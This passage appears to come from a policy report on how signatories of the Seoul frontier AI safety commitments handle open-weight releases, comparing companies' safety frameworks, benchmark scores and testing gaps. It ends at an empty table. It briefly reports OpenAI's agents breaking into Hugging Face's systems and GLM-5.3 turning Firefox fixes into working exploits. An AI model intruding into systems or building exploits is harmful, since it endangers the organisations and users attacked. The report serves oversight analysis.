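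A model could plausibly trail the frontier enough to fall outside the pledge and still have dangerous capabilities. METR cites OpenAI's finding that its deep research tool, before OpenAI applied safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI built that tool on o3, which it released in April 2025 and which scores 147.1 on Epoch AI's index. A year later, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.1, which scores 150.9. The frontier had reached 158.6 by then, so on a literal reading the pledge did not require Z.AI to check whether GLM-5.1 could help novices in this way.

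A similar overall score doesn't show that GLM-5.1 is as good at biology as o3, and the deep research tool could also search the web. But a company can only find out how good its model is at biology by testing it. It would be perverse if the pledge required the first company to reach a dangerous level of ability to test its model, which it could still withdraw, but didn't require a test from a later company that published the weights. The later company may reply that its model adds little risk because similar ones are already available. But it needs to do the assessment before it can make that argument, because the argument is about the assessment's result.

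The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the most advanced models in the world were harmless, the relative test would still cover them, but their developers could release them after running some evaluations and finding little risk.

### Gemma, Phi and Granite

Google keeps its flagship Gemini models closed but publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. Microsoft publishes a family of small models, Phi. The table compares several open releases by signatories with the best model on the day each came out, and with GPT-4o. The scores, from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, suggest that on the strict reading neither company has had to apply the pledge to Gemma or Phi.

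| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Best score that day | Points behind | Compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | June 2024 | 122.4 | 130.0 | 8 | −6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 131.0 | 142.7 | 12 | +2 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | 130.8 | 142.7 | 12 | +2 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 140.7 | 147.5 | 7 | +12 |
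| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | April 2026 | 142.4 | 158.6 | 16 | +14 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | June 2026 | 152.0 | 162.5 | 10 | +23 |

Only Llama 3.1 405B plausibly matched the leader, since one point is well within the uncertainty of the scores.

The three Gemma models are similar in size (27B and 31B mean 27 and 31 billion weights, or parameters). From Gemma 2 to Gemma 4, the score rose by 20 points, but the gap to the frontier doubled from 8 points to 16. Each new Gemma is therefore less likely than the one before to count as a frontier model on a relative test, even though it needs more scrutiny on an absolute test.

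Google can estimate Gemma's risks more quickly by comparing it with an older Gemini model. Gemma 4 31B scores about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in May 2025, eleven months earlier. If Google tested that Gemini model without its safeguards and found it well below every threshold, Gemma 4 is probably below them too. But two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in chemistry ability, and outsiders can retrain Gemma in ways they could never retrain Gemini. If the Gemini model stayed below a threshold only because Google's filters blocked dangerous answers, the comparison would give no reassurance about Gemma's published weights.

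Phi-4, the newest Phi model in Epoch AI's data, shows how much can depend on what counts as a release. Epoch AI dates Phi-4 to 12 December 2024. OpenAI had launched o1 in ChatGPT a week earlier, so Phi-4 started almost 12 points behind the best model. But OpenAI did not offer o1 through its API until 17 December, the release date in Epoch AI's data. If o1 counts only from that date, Phi-4 started about 6 points behind. Phi-4's risks are the same either way. It scores slightly higher than GPT-4o, so Microsoft would probably have had to treat it as a frontier model if the threshold had stayed at its May 2024 level. But the difference is small enough to be measurement error, and strong results on public tests may overstate an open model's capabilities.

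Google DeepMind and Microsoft have frameworks that they could apply to Gemma and Phi. METR found that both frameworks include thresholds and describe tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. But a promise to run such tests on frontier models does not by itself cover Gemma or Phi.

IBM publishes Granite, a family of open-weight models for businesses. Epoch AI's September data include no score for any Granite model, and IBM is not among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR counted in December 2025. IBM and the other signatories promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit, and the text makes no exception for companies that had yet to build a frontier model. IBM might still say that it has no frontier models and therefore nothing to write a framework about.

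### Should smaller models be exempt?

The main argument for exempting smaller models is that they are usually less dangerous. A serious assessment of biological or cyber risk takes experts, time and money, and repeating it for every small variant of a model that can barely follow simple instructions would be wasteful. Large companies could afford the assessments, but they might release fewer models because of the expense, which would hurt researchers who cannot afford to train their own.

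Open models that are some way behind the frontier can also be useful for defence. The hosting site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stopped one attack can prevent millions more. A critic in a Next Web article calls this overstated, because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can adapt.

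However, size is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. Gemma 3 27B scores slightly higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has fifteen times as many parameters and was released less than eight months earlier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that continues, home computers could next year run models that have abilities companies now offer only through an interface, but that no longer count as frontier AI.

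There is some evidence that a model behind the frontier can do real damage. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, outsiders can see the new code before users receive the update. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix can exploit it in the meantime. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, and that each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Z.AI had published the model's weights, and by Epoch AI's measure it was more than half a year behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

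A company could give each new model a short set of tests for the abilities its thresholds describe, and do a full assessment only if the results were worrying. Meta's framework already works a little like this, since the company typically tests a model for cyber risks once it is good enough at programming, regardless of how it ranks against other models. Under such a rule, Gemma, Phi and Granite models would usually need only the short tests, while a model like GLM-5.3 would need a full assessment before its weights were released.

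## Which signatories publish weights, and which have published a safety framework?

The signatories' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. Outsiders would look in a company's framework for its risk thresholds. If a company publishes weights but has no framework, nobody outside it can say which models it would refuse to release.

Eight signatories publish the weights of their strongest model, and five of these have no safety framework of the kind they promised. Twelve keep their strongest model closed, and three of these lack such a framework.

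### The twenty signatories

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a running list of the companies' documents. In December 2025 it contained frameworks from twelve signatories. Six others had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.AI (Zhipu). IBM and Samsung had published documents of another kind.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) later assessed seven of the signatories. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, has experts grade AI companies for the index. Mistral and Z.AI still had no safety framework on 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

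The table gives the date of the latest check for each "none". The releases are examples, limited to general-purpose language models. The last column compares each release with the other models the company offers, because outsiders don't know what models it hasn't released.

| Signatory | Safety framework | Open-weight releases since May 2024 | Is its strongest model among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
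| Cohere | February 2025 | Command A | Yes |
| G42 | February 2025 | Jais 2, with partners | Probably |
| IBM | None by December 2025; summary of existing practices | Granite 3 and 4 | Yes |
| MiniMax | None by December 2025 | MiniMax-01, M1, M2 | Yes |
| Mistral AI | None by June 2026 | Large 2, Large 3, Large 4 | Yes |
| NVIDIA | 2025 | Nemotron family | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | Falcon 3, Falcon-H1 | Yes |
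| Z.AI (Zhipu) | None by June 2026; joint framework with Concordia AI later that year | GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.3 | Yes |
| 01.AI | None by December 2025 | Yi-Coder | No |
| Amazon | February 2025 | None known | No |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | None | No |
| Google | May 2024 | Gemma 2, 3 and 4 | No |
| Inflection AI | None by December 2025 | None known | No |
| Magic | July 2024 | None known | No |
| Meta | February 2025 | Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Not since Muse Spark (2026) |
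| Microsoft | February 2025 | Phi-4 | No |
| Naver | June 2024 | HyperCLOVA X SEED | Probably not |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | gpt-oss | No |
| Samsung Electronics | None by December 2025; framework for on-device AI | None known | No |
| xAI | Draft February 2025, final version August 2025 | Grok 2.5 | No |

Some of these answers are less certain than others. G42 develops its open models with partners, so which models count as its own is debatable. Naver publishes smaller HyperCLOVA X models and has kept its flagship behind its own service, but the published models are close enough to the flagship that a new release could reverse the answer. The entries for Cohere and MiniMax are based on models from 2025.

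Mistral's entry is the most recent. It released Large 4 for anyone to download on 29 October 2026, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*.

IBM and Samsung are borderline cases of signatories that have published a safety framework. In a footnote to an earlier edition of its comparison, METR (2025) described their documents as "similar" to the frameworks and as responses to Seoul. However, METR lists them separately from the frameworks and describes IBM's as a summary of existing AI governance practices, not a framework for managing severe risks. That seems right, since an account of how a company already governs its products is not the kind of framework the signatories promised.

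The table gives the date of each framework's first version, and the contents may have changed a great deal since. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

### Why the open developers are behind

Nine of the 12 companies that keep their strongest model closed (75%) have a safety framework, compared with three of the eight that publish their strongest model's weights (38%).

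A more generous count, which includes IBM's summary, Samsung's on-device framework and Z.AI's joint framework, changes the figures to 83% and 63% and narrows the gap to 20 percentage points. With so few companies, one or two decisions about what to count can change the result considerably.

Some signatories have published both weights and a safety framework, so publishing weights does not necessarily make a company unwilling to write one. Meta published its framework in February 2025, when its strongest models were still open. NVIDIA signed only three days before the Paris deadline. An earlier version of METR's list included NVIDIA among the companies without a framework, but it had published one by December 2025.

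Where a company is based may explain more. None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Z.AI) had a framework in METR's December list. The Future of Life Institute notes that China's rules on generative AI require providers to remove unlawful content, retrain the affected models and report to the authorities. These rules mainly concern chatbot output and do not require companies to publish thresholds for catastrophic risks.

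The large American developers, by contrast, now have a legal reason to keep a framework. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a "large frontier developer" to write one, publish it and comply with it. Most of the signatories with closed flagships are American, so the effects of nationality and openness are hard to separate. China's rules cannot be the whole explanation, since Mistral is French and IBM is American.

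Several of the companies without safety frameworks are among those that most need one. Z.AI and MiniMax publish the weights of their flagship models, but neither has publicly stated in a framework of its own which dangers would stop a release.

A published framework doesn't show whether a company is keeping its promises either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that existed that year and found that a company adopting the best practice from every one of them would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. It criticized the frameworks' vague commitments, which make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has done it.

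The Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks AI companies' promises, graded the sixteen original signatories on whether they had adopted the policies they promised by the deadline of 10 February 2025. None received more than a B-, and six received an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

### How the AI Safety Index scores the pledge

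The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers nine companies, chosen mainly for the strength of their models. Its 37 indicators are grouped into six domains. One indicator, in the information-sharing domain, records whether each company signed the Seoul commitments, whether it has published a safety framework, and how far it has put that framework into practice.

| Company | Signed? | Framework, according to the index |
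|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, substantially implemented |
| Meta | Yes | Published, substantially implemented |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, implementation in progress |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published, implementation in progress |
| xAI | Yes | Published, implementation in progress |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Not published |
| Z.AI | Yes | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | – |
| DeepSeek | No | – |

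The institute gathered this evidence from public documents and from a 35-question survey it sent to the companies on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.AI replied. Seven outside experts then received the evidence and graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They gave one grade for each domain and could weigh its indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score.

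So no company has a separate grade for keeping the Seoul commitments. The indicator is one of ten that the experts considered under information sharing, along with others such as whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its chatbot. Readers can learn very little about the pledge from the grade in that domain. Z.AI, xAI and Alibaba Cloud all received a D, although Z.AI signed without publishing a framework, xAI signed and published one, and Alibaba Cloud never signed.

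The index also grades companies on their safety frameworks. Mistral and Z.AI both lack one, but Mistral received an F and Z.AI a D-. The institute attributes Z.AI's grade largely to the Chinese regulatory environment rather than to leadership by the company.

The entries on implementation depend heavily on what companies report about themselves, which the institute acknowledges it cannot verify. The institute doesn't always use these reports consistently. Google DeepMind answered in the survey that it had fully implemented its framework, but the index lists implementation as still in progress. For Anthropic and Meta, the entries match the companies' answers.

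More importantly for open weights, the indicator covers only a company's framework, not whether the company assessed a particular model or whether the residual risk was below its thresholds when it published the weights. A company could get the best possible entry and still have broken paragraph IV. For companies without a framework, however, the indicator is good evidence that they have broken a simpler promise, since it is easy to check whether a document exists.

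### Z.AI

Z.AI matters most among the companies without a safety framework of their own, because it routinely publishes the weights of its flagship models and had the strongest open model of any signatory in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Z.AI chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The word "yet" comes from the questionnaire, so Z.AI's answer is not a promise to publish a framework.

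The company also said it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its most capable model for dangerous abilities before release, whereas the other four companies that replied had.

Z.AI said in the survey that it had tested its model by fine-tuning it to excel at dangerous tasks in at most two areas. The only one it ticked was deceptive alignment and autonomy, which concerns models that deceive their developers or act on their own. It did not tick biological, chemical or cyber misuse, the areas in which a stranger with a downloaded copy could do the most harm. OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss for biological and cyber tasks to find out how much harm someone could do with it.

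Other answers suggest that Z.AI takes some kinds of safety seriously. It has a Safety Center, where more than ten technical staff work on problems such as preventing users from getting round a model's refusals. Within the previous year it had run a full emergency drill and successfully tested returning a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours. Rolling back GLM in this way would protect only the people who use Z.AI's own service.

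The institute's experts gave Z.AI an F for risk assessment, and Z.AI's overall grade fell from D to D-. The institute still considers the company more transparent than its Chinese peers. Z.AI was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, so some of its gaps are known only because it reported them.

Z.AI did not explain why it had no framework. It said it had not published a separate document, its internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control, because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained about the solutions. It may have the same reason for lacking a framework, but that would be a weak excuse, because the pledge lets companies revise their approaches and twelve companies published frameworks under the same uncertainty.

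Since the survey, Z.AI has released GLM-5.3 in stages, with outside partners evaluating it first. The company has also written the joint framework with Concordia AI, which covers much of the substance of the Seoul commitments.

Whether the joint framework fulfils Z.AI's promise depends on whether the company has committed to following it. The pledge calls for commitments by each company, but much of the framework consists of recommendations to open-weight developers in general. Z.AI could remove the doubt by stating that it will apply the framework to every GLM release.

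### MiniMax and 01.AI

MiniMax published the weights of MiniMax-01 in January 2025 and signed the pledge the following month. Later that year it released two new flagship models, M1 and M2, also with open weights. It promoted M2 mainly for writing software and using tools, and published test results for those skills. It does not appear to have reported any tests of whether these models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

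MiniMax and NVIDIA both signed too late to have a framework ready for the Paris summit, but NVIDIA published one within the year. MiniMax doesn't seem to have given a reason for taking longer. It is not in the Future of Life Institute's index, so there are no survey answers to consult instead.

01.AI signed on the same day as MiniMax but is less worrying, because it no longer trains frontier models and so has little to put in a framework. It became known for its open Yi models, but kept the weights of its strongest, Yi-Lightning, closed when it launched the model in October 2024. Early in 2025 its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said the company would stop training the largest models, and it turned to building business services on top of other developers' models. It had already begun this change when it signed, so it must have thought either that the pledge was still somewhat relevant to its work or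 that signing would not burden it.

### The Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, is one of the most consistently open signatories. After the summit it published Falcon 3 in December 2024 and Falcon-H1 in May 2025. As with MiniMax, the announcements were about efficiency and general ability, and the institute doesn't appear to have reported tests for severe misuse or explained why it hasn't published a safety framework.

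The institute's best defence is probably that its models are small. The largest Falcon-H1 has 34 billion parameters, and on most readings the pledge does not cover such models. But size is an unreliable guide to risk, as Gemma 4 shows, so without some testing the institute cannot be sure that a future Falcon of similar size will be harmless.

A developer that is small or based in the Emirates can still write a framework. G42, also from Abu Dhabi, published one before the Paris summit. It sets thresholds for biological threats and offensive cyber abilities, although G42 is not a leader in either area. METR has drafted an example, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, that a developer in the institute's position could adapt.

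## What do most published frameworks say about releasing weights?

Most safety frameworks do not mention open release. They have a general rule about deploying dangerous models, and a company that applied this rule to published weights would usually have to keep a model closed once it crossed a threshold. Among the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver, Magic and Anthropic, only Google DeepMind's has a specific rule for open release, and that rule permits it.

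Most of the stricter rules come from companies that keep their best models closed anyway. NVIDIA and Cohere publish the weights of their strongest models, but their frameworks contain no capability thresholds and no stated condition for withholding a model.

### Nine frameworks in three groups

METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve existing frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment. NVIDIA's, Cohere's and Magic's do not. Nine also contain capability thresholds, but they are a slightly different nine, because Magic has thresholds and Naver does not. (The remaining three frameworks belong to Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which have each published the weights of a large model.)

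The table sorts the frameworks by how they treat open release. The Google DeepMind quotations come from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the NVIDIA quotations from *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), and the rest from METR's comparison.

| Company | Rule | Decisive words | If a model meant for open release crossed a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
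| Google DeepMind | Specific | "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks" | Google could waive weight security, but the residual risk would still have to be acceptable |
| Microsoft | General | "we will pause development and deployment" | Microsoft would have to bring the risk down to medium or wait |
| Amazon | General | "we will not deploy the model until" it has further safeguards | Amazon would hold it back until safeguards worked |
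| G42 | General | "the model's deployment must be restricted" | G42 would probably keep the weights private |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | General | "we will de-deploy the model" | Anthropic would have to keep the weights secure |
| Magic | General | mitigations "required in order to make our models available for wide use" | Magic would need mitigations that work without its control |
| Naver | General, no thresholds | "only deploy AI systems if those safeguards have proven effective" | No threshold to cross, but safeguards must work first |
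| NVIDIA | General, no thresholds | "approved by an independent committee" | No threshold to cross; a committee would decide |
| Cohere | Silent | None on release | No threshold to cross and no stated consequence |

Two of these placements are debatable. METR does not count Magic among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but Magic requires mitigations before wide use, so it has in effect promised to wait for them. NVIDIA has an approval procedure that covers downloadable models, but no rule about when the committee should refuse approval.

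Anthropic's entry is out of date. METR quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but its index now lists version 3.4. The older text still shows how one closed developer wrote its rules.

### Applying a general rule to a download

The general rules resemble paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, but many of the safeguards these companies list work only while the company runs the model.

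*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a study by an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, with nearly 800 participants, which measured how much the model would help someone plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The study found that the model was below Amazon's threshold overall but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by improving its filters and monitoring those topics more closely.

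Those measures would do little for a downloaded copy. Amazon also took the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as confirmation that its existing safety systems worked, which suggests that participants used the model with those systems in place. If so, the study could not show that publishing the weights would be safe. Amazon keeps Nova closed, so it didn't need to show this. If it wanted to publish a similar model, its framework would require it to evaluate the safeguards that remained after release.

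Microsoft would face a similar problem if a future Phi model reached the company's "high" level. It promises to apply mitigations so that the risk "remains at medium". The mitigations METR quotes include refusals, guidance for customers, monitoring for abuse and phased release to trusted users. The first three would do little to stop someone who had downloaded the model, and a phased release only postpones the problem if its last phase is a public download.

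G42's framework matters more in practice, because G42 develops open models with partners. At its second mitigation level, even a determined attacker should not be able to reliably obtain advice on weapons of mass destruction by bypassing the safeguards. G42 designed these levels for the "intended deployment" of its models and assumed that its information security had held. An attacker who can download the weights does not need to breach that security. If G42 could not reach the required level for an open release, it would have to restrict deployment, most obviously by offering the model only through an interface.

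Naver's rule has the weakest wording. Naver writes that it "should" deploy systems only if the safeguards have proved effective, and that it should keep monitoring them afterwards. It could probably meet the first requirement for the small HyperCLOVA X models it publishes, if they are harmless enough to need few safeguards, but it cannot do the monitoring in the usual way once people run their own copies.

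Anthropic's older policy would have been the hardest to reconcile with releasing weights, because it required steps that a company cannot take with copies it does not control. Once a model needed the safeguards that Anthropic called ASL-3, the company had to show, among other things, that it would promptly identify and fix successful attacks. If it could not meet the standard or find an adequate interim measure, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one.

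A developer might answer that better technology will allow safeguards to survive a release. Most general rules would permit this, since their wording requires adequate safeguards rather than a closed release. Casper and colleagues expect that technical safeguards for open models will only ever resist a limited degree of intervention, but that could be enough for a model just above a threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, sets a fairer test than most of the frameworks. It requires mitigations to be robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning, given how the company releases and distributes the model.

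### Does a security requirement amount to a ban?

Eleven of the twelve frameworks, all except Naver's, include measures to protect weights from theft, and most of them require stronger protection as a model becomes more dangerous. An open release makes the weights available to everyone, including the people these measures are meant to keep out.

When a framework requires a company to protect a model's weights, it seems to also ban the company from publishing them, because the reasons given for protecting weights apply equally to published ones. Magic writes that its deployment mitigations generally depend on its models being "securely in our possession". Google DeepMind similarly explains that releasing or tampering with weights may allow people to remove the safeguards and use any critical capabilities.

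But most of the requirements concern theft or "unauthorized" access, which does not include a company's own decision to publish its weights. California's Senate Bill 53 likewise requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer. Cohere's framework, like the Seoul text, also refers to "unreleased" weights. Read literally, many of these rules do not address which weights a company may release.

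Publication also differs from theft because it gives defenders the model too, whereas after a secret theft only the thief has it and nobody knows to prepare. How much this helps depends on the danger. Google DeepMind recommends no more than moderately strong security for models that greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because automated defences could adapt after a theft. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it warns that some defences are difficult to build, so a leak could be highly damaging. Giving defenders the model is therefore likely to help much more against hackers than against someone making a pathogen.

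Microsoft's wording comes closest to a literal ban on releasing weights. For a model rated "high", its examples of requirements include encrypting the weights and, for the most capable models, limiting access to them to core research, safety and security teams. The level of security depends on the model's score before mitigations, whereas the decision to deploy depends on the risk that remains after them. If Microsoft trained a "high" model to refuse dangerous requests so reliably that the remaining risk was only medium, it could deploy the model but would still have to restrict access to the weights. To publish weights, it would need to change the framework or produce a model that never had the dangerous ability.

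For the other companies, a security requirement is better understood as a strong presumption against publishing. If a company guards a model's weights because of what criminals could do with them, and later publishes them, it should be able to explain what changed. Defences may have improved, or further tests may have shown that the model was less dangerous than the company feared. A more capable open-weight model may also already be on the market, in which case an example framework that METR (2025) drafted waives its security requirement.

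### Google DeepMind's exception

Google DeepMind's text answers the question directly for its own models. The company sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Since April 2026 it has also set lower "tracked" levels for some dangers. When a model reaches one of these levels for misuse, Google will accept the risk of releasing it under two conditions:

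- **Deployment.** Mitigations have reduced the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level.
- **Security.** The weights have the recommended protection, *or* Google judges the protection adequate for another reason, *or* it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

Google can set aside the security requirement for an open release, so the requirement is not a ban. The exception appears only in the second condition, and an open release must still meet the first, which applies to every external deployment.

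That is a demanding condition for a model at a critical level. Google's assessment may consider how likely people are to circumvent or deactivate the mitigations, and Google says that releasing weights may let people remove them. It may also consider the scope of the deployment, which is widest for a public download. If the assessors took these points seriously, they would give little credit to refusals and none to monitoring.

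One might object that this reading makes the exception pointless. If an open release must already have an acceptable residual risk, why weigh its benefits as well? But without the exception, Google could not publish the weights of such a model even if the residual risk *was* acceptable, because the recommended protection would still apply. The residual risk might be acceptable because few people have tried to misuse similar models, or because comparable models are already public. (The latter is an availability clause, and it gives Google considerable room.)

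Google's conditions for accepting a risk have become somewhat firmer. According to METR's quotations, version 3.0 of Google's framework introduced them with "if, for example", so they were only illustrations. Version 3.1 uses only "if". Google also raised the recommended security for models that reach its weapons, cyber or manipulation levels, but it kept the exception for open release.

The exception has no upper limit. Google repeats it even for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. It recommends exceptional security for models at that level and warns that unrestricted access could be catastrophic without an effective defence. Google seems unlikely to publish such a model, but the framework leaves the decision to the company's judgement and contains no method for comparing benefits with risks.

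None of this has much effect on a Gemma model that is below every level, because Google treats the risk of such a model as acceptable without further conditions. The main uncertainty is whether Google would notice if a Gemma model reached a level. For models that are not at the frontier, Google says in the framework only that it "may" do a lighter check, based on features such as their size and general test scores, to decide whether they need a full assessment.

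### How NVIDIA scores risk

NVIDIA and Cohere need rules for open release more than most of these companies do. METR's December 2025 list shows update dates for four frameworks, but not for NVIDIA's or Cohere's. The current version of NVIDIA's framework applies from August 2025.

Cohere's framework covers risks including malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code. METR notes that the framework emphasizes risks in particular domains rather than focusing only on catastrophes. The safeguards METR quotes for deployed models include blocklists, classifiers and human review of unsafe outputs. Cohere can apply these when it runs a model for its customers, but not to copies that others run. The framework sets no threshold, so it is unclear what finding would lead Cohere to keep a model's weights private.

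NVIDIA's framework is more elaborate. According to Simkin and colleagues, the company first gives each model a risk score from MR1 to MR5, which is the highest of its scores on three criteria: what the model can do, where people will use it, and how autonomously it acts. A system that recognizes objects in a shop might be MR1. A model with a "wide-variety of undefined capabilities", or an agent that acts without user approval, is MR5.

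The score determines who has to approve the model. At MR1 and MR2, engineers document their test results, and at MR3 they also document their mitigations. MR4 requires a detailed risk assessment and the approval of a business unit leader. At MR5, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, has to approve the assessment.

Ordinary mitigations cannot lower this first score, but restricting the model's use can. NVIDIA could reduce a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing it for a well-defined purpose and using technical controls to prevent any other use. That would be difficult with published weights, so an open general-purpose model should normally stay at MR5.

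The detailed assessment then gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2. A hazard scores higher if it is harder to detect or predict. The maximum score is therefore 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

The formula has no term for how many people a hazard would harm. A very unlikely hazard has a frequency of 1, so it can never score more than 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even if it would kill millions. A chatbot that often gives rude answers scores higher, because that hazard is frequent (4), transient (0.5), immediate (2), easy to detect (0.5) and random (2), which gives 4 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 25. This is a serious flaw in a method for assessing catastrophic risks, especially because Simkin and colleagues regard the relative scores of different risks as more useful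 than the exact numbers. They add that NVIDIA will test frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios, which might bring rare disasters to the committee's attention in another way.

NVIDIA applies mitigations and scores the hazard again. In the framework's example, a model that could spread disinformation starts with a score of 49. NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds a hidden watermark to its output, which reduces the score to 5. (The listed values cannot produce 49, so the example must be only illustrative.) Someone who runs the model on their own computer could remove the prompt filter, ignore the rate limit and probably leave out the watermark, which would return the score to about 49.

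Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" when people can download a model, though they do not think the remaining risk is always higher. They say the deployment strategy needs careful consideration, but they do not set a maximum score for any release, open or closed. The committee can presumably refuse a release, and NVIDIA's risk teams have authority to intervene in launch decisions, but outsiders cannot predict when either would act.

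### Nemotron

NVIDIA published the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, on 4 June 2026. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a "frontier-scale general purpose reasoning and chat model" for tasks such as running AI agents and doing high-stakes analysis.

This is hard to reconcile with the framework, which states that NVIDIA is not currently developing frontier models. Part of the explanation is that NVIDIA's definition covers only a model that "exceeds" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, whereas the Seoul definition also includes models that match them. A developer could therefore release a model equal to the world's best without meeting NVIDIA's definition.

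Nemotron 3 Ultra does not meet the framework's definition of "frontier". In NVIDIA's own comparison with three Chinese open models, it tied for first place on a test of agent productivity, with 91%. On a coding test it scored 54%, behind GLM-5.1's 64% and Kimi K2.6's 67%. NVIDIA's marketing and its framework use "frontier" in different senses, so both can be accurate.

The model's risk score should not depend on this definition, since the MR table is based on the range of a model's abilities and its autonomy. A general-purpose model for building agents fits MR5 best. But the table also lists "text generation" at MR2, and NVIDIA's documentation describes the model's intended task as "text generation, reasoning, and chat". An assessor who relied on that description could give it a much lower score, and no committee would have to approve it.

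According to its framework, NVIDIA stores the relevant data from its risk evaluations in model cards, the documents that accompany each release. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA reports an analysis of bias in the training data. In the broader assessment, about 12% of samples explicitly mention gender, compared with 0.9% of the samples about finance. NVIDIA recommends that developers consider bias audits and further training on more balanced data. The analysis is useful to a bank that wants to adapt the model, and large-scale discrimination is one of the hazards the framework lists for frontier models. But it provides no evidence about the other listed hazards, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, which matter more for the Seoul commitments.

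In its framework, NVIDIA also promises to restrict unsafeguarded fine-tuning of frontier models in NeMo Customizer, the company's tool for adapting models. But once a model's weights are public, people can fine-tune it with other tools. NVIDIA encourages fine-tuning of its open models, and it recommends a version of the much smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August 2026, mainly for customization. That doesn't break the promise, because Lightning is not a frontier model, but a company could hardly restrict fine-tuning of a model it published for that purpose.

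The committee's judgement will matter more for the next generation of models. In December 2026 NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4, a family of what it calls "open, frontier multimodal models", with the first due in early 2027. According to Infobae's *Nvidia lanzará en 2027 Nemotron 4, una IA de código abierto* (2026), NVIDIA has committed more than $100 billion to data-centre and cloud capacity over five years, increasingly to train open models. It can afford to give the models away because it sells the chips that people need to run them.

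NVIDIA also introduced a set of tests, Model Risk Bench, which covers areas including cybersecurity, data protection and bias. Companies can use it to find problems in a model, retrain the model and test it again. This should help careful users, but someone who wants to misuse Nemotron 4 will not run the tests, so protection against misuse depends on the decision NVIDIA makes before it publishes the weights.

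## How has Meta decided which weights to publish?

Meta published the weights of its best models until 2025, kept those of Muse Spark private in April 2026, and returned to open weights that August. It has had a safety framework since February 2025 and rewrote it in April 2026. The new version has more specific rules for open-weight models than any of the nine frameworks compared above. Even so, Meta does not appear to have ever said it withheld weights because a model crossed a threshold. Its public explanations mostly concern competition and who should control AI.

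### From "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations"

Both versions start from a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, Meta describes "threat scenarios", or ways someone could use a model to cause it. Meta then rates each new model by how much it would help someone carry out those scenarios.

The table compares version 1.1, from February 2025, with version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

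| Rating | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
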